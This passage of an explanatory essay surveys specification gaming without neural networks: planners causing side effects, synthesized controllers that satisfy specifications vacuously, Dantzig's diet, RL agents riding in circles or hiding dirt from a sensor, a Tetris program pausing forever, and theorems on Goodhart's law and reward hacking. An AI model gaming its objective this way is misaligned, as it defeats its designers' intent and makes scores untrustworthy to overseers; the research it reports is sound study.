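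Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) quotes one of these stories from the dissertation. In it, a character named Henry tries to get a piece of cheese from himself. He decides not to trick himself, since he feels he has been honest with himself. He refuses his own request because he has dominance over himself. Then he offers himself a worm in exchange and asks himself where to find one. The rules for persuasion apparently did not require the two parties to be different people. Each step follows from the rules and the plan is absurd, but Henry harms nothing, so the story shows a faulty description of the world more than a harmful side effect.

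A later program, a rebuilt version of TALE-SPIN, came closer to what the thesis describes. A reader's comment under Wardrip-Fruin's post relays a story from Michael Cox, who fed the program's tales to Meta-AQUA, the story-understanding program he created. In one run, police came to a family's home to find hidden marijuana. They could beat people to make them talk, and this action had no precondition that the police believe the victim had the information. Nobody in the family knew where the drugs were, so the police beat every member in turn.

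The commenter blames the missing precondition. Adding it would have spared the people who knew nothing, but the police would still have beaten anyone they thought knew the answer, because the action's effects included getting the answer, the goal was to have it, and the goal included no penalty for injuries.

These two events, a story generator's comic failure and a second-hand anecdote, are too little evidence to show how often planners do damage, and the only victims in both were fictional. The best-known TALE-SPIN stories are also a biased sample. Grand Text Auto (2008) points out that the literary scholar Espen Aarseth relied on selected failed stories when he judged that the program does not work. Nobody can easily rerun it to count the good and bad stories, because the original code seems to be lost. Damage by planners in practical use may be rare, or it may go unrecorded because an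 engineer who sees a bad plan corrects the problem description and tries again, as researchers do with a bad fitness function.

Meehan's fondest memory was of adding a rule and watching what happened, because he couldn't predict exactly how it would interact with all the others, even though he had written the rules himself and could read every one.

### Telling a planner what to leave alone

Weld and Etzioni proposed giving planners explicit constraints against harm. The stronger of their two constraints is called *dont-disturb*. To protect the thesis, a user could forbid the planner from making "this file is on tape or on the disk" false of any file. Formally, let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the state after step *j*. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if, whenever *C* is true of an object in *W*₀, it is also true of that object in every later *W*ⱼ, so the planner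 doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks whether any of its effects could break a constraint. Deleting the thesis would, because the thesis would then be neither on disk nor on tape. The planner can then look for extra steps that remove the conflict, such as archiving the thesis before deleting it. That plan has two steps, the same as deleting the logs and the photos, and either would be acceptable to the user. If an action breaks a constraint only under certain conditions, the planner can instead prevent those conditions. If neither approach works, it must drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal, and if there is none, it must reject the request.

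The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan. For example, a planner may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni rank the user's goal below *dont-disturb* but above *restore*, so an agent would refuse a direct order to destroy files but would leave a mess if the job required it.

Each check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. Knowing what to protect is harder. A planner with the constraint about files might still delete someone's photos an hour before a presentation because a copy exists on a tape in another building. Protecting every fact in the description would prevent the planner from doing anything. Some tasks also legitimately involve losses. Weld and Etzioni give the example of an omelette, which requires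 breaking eggs, so the question is how many. Asking for as few as possible may force the planner to compare every plan that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the planner has all the relevant information about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that actions always have their expected effects. They present their scheme as an illustration of the problem, not as the right way to build agents.

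Later work has tried to shorten the list of things a user must think of. Toryn Klassen and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), define a side effect by how it changes other agents' ability to pursue their own goals. By that definition, deleting the thesis is bad because its author can no longer submit it, so nobody needs to write a separate rule about files without backups. Someone must still tell the planner who the other agents are and what they might want. Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan, in *Goal Alignment* (2024), trace many badly specified goals to the user's false expectations about what the agent will do. Someone who asks for more disk space may not mention a thesis because they assume the agent would never delete it. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent ask the user questions to work out the intended goal.

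### Controllers that are provably correct

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification in logic, and a tool either builds a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. A planner in a simple, predictable world needs to find only one sequence of actions that works. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) explains that a synthesized controller must satisfy its specification however its environment behaves. The environment is everything the controller does not control, such as users, sensors or the other parts of a chip.

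The guarantee covers only the specification the engineer wrote. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that lets two processes take turns with a shared resource. The specification requires that the arbiter never grant access to both processes at once and that every request eventually receive a grant. One correct arbiter responds to requests. Another ignores them and grants access to each process in turn forever. The second arbiter is also correct because every request eventually receives a grant, even though it grants access that neither process requested.

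Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest tightening the rule from "if there is a request, a grant will follow" to "there is a request if and only if a grant will follow". Taken literally, the new rule is impossible to satisfy, because any moment without a request rules out all future grants, yet a later request would require one. A synthesis tool would at least report that problem. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that an omission in a specification is harder to notice than an excessive requirement, because the tool returns a working controller without showing which choices the specification left open and how it filled them in.

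The problem is more troubling when the specification includes assumptions about the environment. Engineers need these assumptions because few controllers can cope with every environment. Such a specification usually has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumption, the controller must satisfy the guarantee". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach's promise to win if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep that promise by winning or by injuring a player.

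Their first technical example is a controller that receives requests, *r*, and issues grants, *g*. The specification is

(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*)

G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". ¬*r* W *g* means that there is no request until there is a grant, and none ever if no grant comes. The part before the main arrow is the assumption that requests keep coming forever and that, after each request, the environment waits for a grant before making another. The part after the arrow is the guarantee that every request receives a grant at the next step.

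An engineer who writes this wants a controller that grants requests promptly, and such a controller is easy to build. But a controller that never grants anything satisfies the specification too. There are only three things the environment can do:

- It never makes a request. Then requests do not keep coming, and the assumption is false.
- It makes one request and waits for a grant that never arrives. Requests stop, so the assumption is false again.
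- It makes a second request. It has then failed to wait for a grant, which also makes the assumption false.

The specification requires the controller to meet its guarantees only if the environment satisfies the assumption. The controller makes that impossible, so the assumption is false in every case and the specification is true whether or not the controller meets its guarantees.

Bloem and colleagues set out the scores that this form of specification assigns:

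| | Assumption broken | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee broken** | 1 | 0 |
| **Guarantee kept** | 1 | 1 |

The useless controller is always in the left column and scores 1. It is in the top cell if the environment ever makes a request, and in the bottom cell if it never does. The prompt controller also scores 1, so the score doesn't favour it over the useless one. A secondary preference could even favour the useless controller. A circuit that never does anything is among the smallest possible, and Bloem and colleagues note of a similar example that a tool trying to produce a small circuit may exploit the freedom to ignore requests.

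One remedy is to change what counts as satisfying the specification. GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, has a stricter reading that depends on the order of events. It applies to safety conditions, whose violations can be detected at a definite moment, and requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. For example, "every request receives a grant at the next step" is a safety guarantee. If the first request arrives and the next step brings no grant, the controller fails the specification because it broke its guarantee while the environment was still waiting, as it should.

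If the engineer relaxes the guarantee to require only that every request eventually receive a grant, the useless controller meets the specification again, even under the stricter reading. However long it has gone without issuing a grant, it could still issue one later, so at no point has it violated the guarantee. The environment must either stop making requests or make one too early, and the assumption fails as before.

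Another approach changes the scores. Bloem and colleagues describe a cooperative version that awards 1 when the assumption and the guarantee both hold, 0.75 when only the guarantee does, 0.25 when only the assumption does, and 0 when neither does. Once a request arrives, the useless controller scores 0 instead of 1. Methods that aim for this kind of cooperation had drawbacks, however, and none in the survey met all four of its requirements for a good controller. An engineer can also check beforehand whether the environment could keep the assumption no matter what the controller did. The request example fails this check, which would alert the engineer, but the check is so strict that it rejects the specification even though a good controller exists for it. Seven years later, Raju and colleagues still wrote that assumptions give synthesized controllers an incentive to work against those assumptions,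 and that existing methods could only partly reduce this incentive.

The request controller is a constructed example, and neither paper reports a factory or chip that failed this way. The argument above still proves that the useless controller satisfies the specification, but it doesn't show how often tools return such controllers or how often engineers miss them.

A controller synthesized from a logical specification can still be hard to read. Kress-Gazit and Torfah compare handwritten arbiters with ones that a synthesis tool produced. The handwritten arbiter for three processes has three short "if" statements, one for each process. The tool's version has 15 numbered states and many complicated conditions for moving between them. Newer methods search for controllers with fewer states and simpler structure. Others mark which of a controller's choices the specification forced and which the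 tool made freely. This marking would have drawn attention to the arbiter that ignores requests.

### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, who developed the standard method for solving linear programs, describes in *The Diet Problem* (1990) how he once gave an exact solver a faulty objective. In the early 1950s his doctor advised him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. The program would limit his calories, meet his nutritional needs and make him feel as full as possible. He measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

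The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Vinegar is nearly all water, so it could have scored well only if the data understated its water content. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and ran the program again, and the new diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After he limited bouillon cubes, the next diet included two pounds of bran.

This really happened to Dantzig, although he wrote it down decades later and evidently enjoyed telling it. As in the stories about evolution, fixing one exploit exposed the next. The vinegar resembles the carbon atoms piled on a single point, where a model produced incorrect results for a case nobody had checked. The bouillon cubes are more like the lens 20 metres thick, because Dantzig had left out a limit that seemed too obvious to state. Unlike evolution, which found its solutions through random changes, Dantzig's method works systematically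 towards an optimum and can prove that it has reached one.

### What an exact answer rules out

A neural network may do something unwanted because its training examples were unrepresentative, because training stopped at a poor solution, or because it learned a goal that nobody gave it. An evolved program may do so because of an unlucky mutation or a search that got stuck. None of these explanations applies to an exact solver, which has no training examples or weights and does not depend on a lucky starting point.

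The last condition in the definition of misaligned optimization is that the result *r* scores at least as high as every acceptable candidate. An exact solver always meets this condition, because it proves that *U(r)* ≥ *U(c)* for every candidate *c* in its search space. If it returns something unacceptable when something acceptable was available, the cause must be the objective, the constraints or the data behind them, all of which the designer supplied, and a better search can't help.

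This is stronger evidence than the evolved programs against the view that misaligned optimization is a property of neural networks, because it also rules out randomness and weak search as causes. But exact or powerful optimizers don't always do harm. Chess engines, for example, search very hard for checkmate, which is what their users want.

Exact methods do have an advantage once somebody has noticed the failure. Dantzig could find the missing limit on bouillon cubes and add it, Cox could point to the missing precondition, and Bloem and colleagues could point to a single cell in a table of scores. After the repair, the solver can prove that the new limit holds in every case. This is the attraction of proposals to build safe AI on formal proof. But the proof covers only the limits that somebody has written down, so proving that a diet stays within the limit on bouillon cubes does not rule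 out too much bran.

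## Reinforcement learning before deep networks

An exact solver starts with a complete description of its problem, but in reinforcement learning, a program called an agent has to learn by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its objective is the total reward over time, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. As Randløv (1998) explained in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, part of the appeal is that the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, without needing to know the right action in any situation.

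The simplest agents need no neural network. They keep a table with an entry *Q(s,a)* for each state *s* and action *a*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Sarsa, a standard learning method, corrects one entry after each step:

*Q(s,a)* ← *Q(s,a)* + α[*r* + γ*Q(s′,a′)* − *Q(s,a)*]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An entry goes up when the outcome is better than predicted and down when it is worse.

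### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent on a simulated bicycle with a version of Sarsa. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean. It first had to stay upright, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. That reward matched what the researchers wanted, and after about 500 falls on average the agent could balance for 1,000 seconds.

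The second task was to ride to a target 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent would almost never get there by chance. In one balancing run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, a technique from behavioural psychology that rewards small steps towards the desired behaviour. The agent earned a bonus for riding towards the target but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the reward available this way as infinite.

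The fix is to penalize riding away as well, and Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its target. About twenty years later, stronger learning algorithms solved a similar riding task without any shaping.

Whether this agent was a neural network depends on how loosely one uses the term. Randløv's Danish article describes neurons and weights, but *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv's follow-up on the balancing task, calls the method "table look-up" and also shows it as a network with no hidden layers, meaning that inputs connect directly to outputs. The two descriptions are compatible. If the bicycle's possible states are divided into boxes, and each box has its own input that is switched on only when the bicycle is in that box, then the output for an action is a single weight, equal to the table entry for that box and action. The agent that rode to the target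 had one such component for balance and another, apparently of the same simple kind, for steering. Neither had the many layers of a modern deep network.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot alongside the bicycle example. The robot's trainers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The usual retellings leave out how the robot chose its moves, so it can't be counted as a case without a neural network.

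### Why a lap should earn nothing

Suppose the bicycle starts ten steps from its target, and each step towards the target earns +1 while each step away earns 0. A lap of four steps towards the target and four steps back earns +4 and leaves the bicycle where it started. Riding straight to the target earns +10 plus a prize for arriving, and ends the ride. Without discounting, enough laps will earn more than the direct ride, however large the prize. If the prize is 100, 28 laps earn 112 and the direct ride earns 110.

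Discounting limits the gain from circling but may not remove it. With γ = 0.99, the value Randløv used for balancing, circling forever has a discounted return of about 51. The reward for reaching the target would have to exceed about 45 to make riding there the better choice. This calculation doesn't depend on how the agent stores its policy, so an agent that learned to maximize this reward would ride in circles whether it used a table or a deep network.

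Ng and colleagues worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the target. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

With γ = 1, each step towards the target earns +1 and each step away earns −1. The lap that used to earn +4 now earns 4 − 4 = 0.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Suppose the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₜ. After discounting, its bonuses add up to

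[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)] + … + [γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − γᵗ⁻¹Φ(*s*ₜ₋₁)] = γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, and the first term on the right disappears. If the task goes on forever, that term shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

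Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. In the bicycle example, Φ(*s*₀) is −10. With γ = 0.99, riding straight to the target and circling forever both earn bonuses that total exactly 10, so their total rewards differ only because of the prize.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy score best, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant. The bicycle and soccer bonuses were unsafe in this way.

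A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving the bonus makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials in its table. The bonus therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct.

Unsafe bonuses remained in use after the theorem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) warns that designers who simply reward a few important states can still mislead their agents in the same way. But the safe bonus typically gives some reward at almost every step, which makes the reward function harder for people to interpret.

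### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem guarantees that hints meeting its conditions, even bad ones, don't change which policy is optimal under the original reward. If that reward differs from the intended goal, the preserved policy is the wrong one. Separate theorems about hackable rewards address whether one reward can safely stand in for another.

CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, had a faulty reward of this second kind. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a deep reinforcement learning agent to maximize these points, on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other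 boats and went the wrong way round the course. The agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The boat's loop has the same structure as the bicycle's, in that part of each lap earned points and the rest carried no penalty. The bicycle went unpenalized on the ride back, and the boat went unpenalized while the targets reappeared.

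OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, so there was no correct objective for the theorem to preserve. If the main reward had been for finishing the race, the targets could have served as hints, with Φ equal to the number of targets currently knocked over. With γ = 1, hitting a target would add 1 to the reward and its reappearance would subtract 1, so a lap of the lagoon would add nothing overall.

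CoastRunners and the bicycle differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a deep network. A network may have helped the boat's agent time its laps. But the network isn't needed to explain why circling scored higher than racing, because the scoring rules already favored circling before training began. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) call models trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to exploiting their objectives. Their evidence is a curated collection of 26 surprising cases, mostly from deep learning, so it can't show whether agents that use tables are less prone to such exploitation.

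Faulty rewards also appear in research on safety-critical systems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### A cleaning robot with a safe bonus

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a faulty reward accompanied by a safe bonus in a simulated room of 25 squares, with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent could vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The intended goal was to get dirt into the bin, but the agent's reward depended on a sensor's count of the squares that didn't look dirty.

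Osei used a deep Q-network, which estimates the *Q* values with a neural network, although the room is small enough that a table might have been enough. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Osei also added a potential-based bonus for moving towards the dirt or the bin. After 500 training episodes, the agent finished with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24, but it had only covered two patches and had delivered nothing.

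Two policies that Osei wrote by hand, with no learning and no network, show that the sensor was at fault. Across 20 random layouts, a policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. A policy that always tried to deliver it averaged 23.9 and put 3.6 patches in the bin. The two scores were nearly equal, and covering dirt is quicker because it saves the trip to the bin.

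Osei then penalized the agent for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The new agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two patches. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because this agent trained for 800 episodes and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. An earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. The results also come from a single room layout, and Osei could write the penalty only because both ways of fooling the sensor were already known.

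### The paused game of Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a system of two programs that played Nintendo games without a hand-written reward or a neural network. The first program examined a recording of Murphy playing and looked for locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory whose values tended to go up, as a score or a level number does. The second tried out sequences of button presses in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and chose those that made these values rise the most. The system was closer to a planner than to a reinforcement learning agent, because it searched for good moves during play and did not learn a policy.

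The system completed the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. But in Tetris, where a player fits falling pieces together to complete rows, it placed the pieces worse than random play would and never completed a row. Murphy suspected this was because the game gives a few points for each piece placed, so dropping pieces quickly looked like progress. When the next piece was about to end the game, the system paused it and never resumed.

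The program is famous for pausing Tetris, but it had already gone wrong by then. Optimization is misaligned only if an acceptable alternative was available. There may have been none once the screen was full, but there were plenty while the program was stacking pieces badly. It did so partly because its inferred objective favoured quick points and partly because its search looked only a limited way ahead. As the screen filled and some of the simulated futures began to include the end of the game, a little of its play was what one would expect in Tetris.

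Pausing was more useful in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. When the situation looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time, until its search found a promising sequence of moves. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy attributes the pausing to memory values, such as the position in the music, that keep rising while the game is paused, so a pause probably counted as modest progress.

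Murphy unintentionally gave the program a way to pause the game. The search built its moves from pieces of recorded play, and the recordings included the Start button, which pauses the game, because Murphy had pressed it to get through the opening menus. Murphy was reluctant to simply ban the button. A ban would have limited what the program could do and prevented the pause, but the program would still have stacked its pieces just as badly and then lost.

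## Why searching harder can make a wrong objective worse

Evolved programs, exact solvers and bicycle-riding agents have little in common except that each came from a search for a high score on an imperfect objective. A general argument predicts trouble for all of them. It has three premises:

- The objective omits or misjudges something the designer cares about.
- A strong search finds candidates with extreme scores.
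- Among candidates with extreme scores, the objective and the intended goal come apart.

A strong search therefore tends to return a candidate that scores very well but serves the goal badly. None of the premises is specific to neural networks or any other model class.

The score and the true value can diverge in two ways. The score might rise faster than the true value, so that the designer gets less than the score indicated but still gains from more search. Or the true value might fall while the score keeps rising. Searching harder makes things worse only in the second case, and much of the theory is about when that happens.

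### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked in writing about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control events. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, a search for high scores also selects for errors in the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest player is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, since any inexact measure has some error to select for.

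In the extremal variant, the search reaches candidates unlike those for which the measure was accurate. For example, the physicists' model worked well for ordinary arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search found one with the atoms piled on a single point.

The causal variant occurs when an action changes the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers raised its score in much the same way.

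The adversarial variant requires another agent with goals of its own. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The evolved programs and planners described so far did not need goals of their own to defeat their objectives.

### Choosing the best of *n*

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each candidate has a true value *V*, and the objective measures it with an error *X*, so its score is *U* = *V* + *X*. *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search examines *n* random candidates and returns the one with the highest score, so *n* represents its search power.

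The scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is true value and half is error, so the winner's expected true value is about 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, the expected score is about 5.45 and the expected true value is about 2.72.

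The gap between score and value has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the designer is still almost a full point better off for having searched harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, a candidate with score *u* has an expected true value of

*u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread. The fraction is positive, so under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value. A designer who knows the two variances can correct the forecast by multiplying each score by this fraction, but that doesn't change which candidate comes first.

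In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) partly relax the independence assumption by letting the error depend on the true value, while keeping both normally distributed. As long as value varies more than error, true value still rises without limit as the search selects for higher scores. They call this case benign because true value keeps rising even though the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero among the highest scorers.

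### Rare, enormous errors

Normal errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the scoring program, regardless of its true value. The fault adds thousands of points, and the amount varies widely between these candidates. Once the search finds one of them, the highest-scoring candidate will be one that triggers the fault, and its expected true value is about zero, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

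| Candidates searched | Score without faults | True value without faults | True value with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A search of 100 candidates has about a 90% chance of missing the fault in the objective, while a search of 10,000 almost certainly finds it, so the designer with the weaker search usually gets the better result.

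The general result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, *e*ᵗˣ · P(*X* > *x*) grows without limit as *x* increases, for every positive *t*. Power laws, under which doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a roughly constant factor, are an example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered a search that accepts only candidates scoring at least *t*, and asked what happens as *t* rises. They proved that if error and value are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, then

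E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

In the limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates equals the average for all candidates, so the search gains nothing. But there is also a proof that if the error is independent of true value and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average for the accepted candidates keeps growing forever.

The tail of the error distribution strongly affects whether a high score reflects value or error. A candidate can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times likelier. If value stays normal but large errors follow a power law with a density proportional to 1/*x*⁴, the candidate with no value is about 17,000 times likelier.

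When the error is independent of the true value, the true value can fall from its peak as the search gets stronger, but not below the average of a random choice, because a better candidate always needs a smaller error in its favor to reach the threshold. Search can do worse than a random choice only if the error depends on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls without limit as the search gets stronger. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly finds that heavier tails can turn strong optimization from useless into harmful.

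Even a high correlation between the measure and the goal offers limited protection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 may become counterproductive once the search keeps less than the top 14% of candidates. They estimate that safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. Each candidate was a single number that set how strongly the program adjusted its recommendations after feedback. The test used to score candidates underestimated how easily the user's tastes would drift. Across 100,000 candidates, test results and real satisfaction correlated at 0.8. But the candidate with the best test result, 61,099, had a real satisfaction score of only 986, while the highest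 satisfaction score among the candidates was 56,539. They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the problem can occur without a neural network or a complicated candidate.

### Leaving out something that shares a resource

A common reason objectives fail is that improving one thing often uses up something else, and treating the error as random ignores this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, each of which a person wants more of. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so once those run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The objective rewards only some of the attributes.

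"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16. The objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

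At first, shifting resources towards revenue and quality helps everyone. When all four attributes reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the objective is only 10 at that point, and it can still rise to 14.1 if diversity and well-being drop to zero. The total is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The same reasoning works for any objective of this kind. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can raise the score by giving up a little of that attribute for a little more of something the objective rewards. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

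That may not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name if three conditions hold:

- The optimizer pushes the objective as high as it can go, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.
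- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm. In the example, the loss was small because diversity and well-being could not go below zero.

The theorem also suggests ways to avoid the loss. If the optimizer has to keep the omitted attributes constant, as Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraint would require, any increase in the objective can be a real improvement. In the example, though, that rule would prevent any improvement, because the system already uses its whole budget. The designer could instead change the objective in stages. The first objective would count only revenue and diversity, with the other two attributes held constant, and would move revenue and diversity from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. A second objective could then do the same for engagement quality and well-being, bringing the total to 20. The designer would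 have to be able to tell which attributes matter most at each stage, and the optimizer would have to be able to hold the rest constant.

### Rewards that are safe however hard an agent optimizes

Ng and colleagues' theorem identified bonuses that don't change which policy is best. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked for a stronger guarantee, that no increase in a proxy reward can ever reduce the true reward. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected total of the proxy reward under a policy π, and *J*₂(π) for the expected total of the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

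*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if an agent could raise it while lowering the true reward by switching from some policy π to another policy π′. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Unhackable proxies can exist when the agent has a limited number of policies. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner, and it either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. But a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never earn a higher proxy reward by leaving the house dirtier.

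This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with a probability of 90%, its expected proxy reward is 0.9 and the expected value to the owner is 1.9. If it cleans only the attic, both are 1. Switching to the attic would therefore raise the proxy reward but leave the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that when every stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random) is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The proof is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start to choose a policy and then stick with it. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, so both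 rewards can be rescaled to make the worst policy worth 0 and the best worth 1. Suppose another policy is worth 0.4 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward. An agent that plays the best policy with a probability of 55%, and otherwise the worst, earns 0.55 on each. Switching to this mixture raises the proxy from 0.4 to 0.55 and lowers the true reward from 0.7 to 0.55. The same argument works for any policy that the two rescaled rewards value differently, so unhackable rewards must agree on the value of each policy after rescaling, and therefore rank all policies identically.

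The theorem applies to any finite decision problem, whether the agent stores its policy in a table or a network. But an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable reward. A reward counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no search would ever encounter that pair. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking, but experiments are needed to find out how often the true reward falls.

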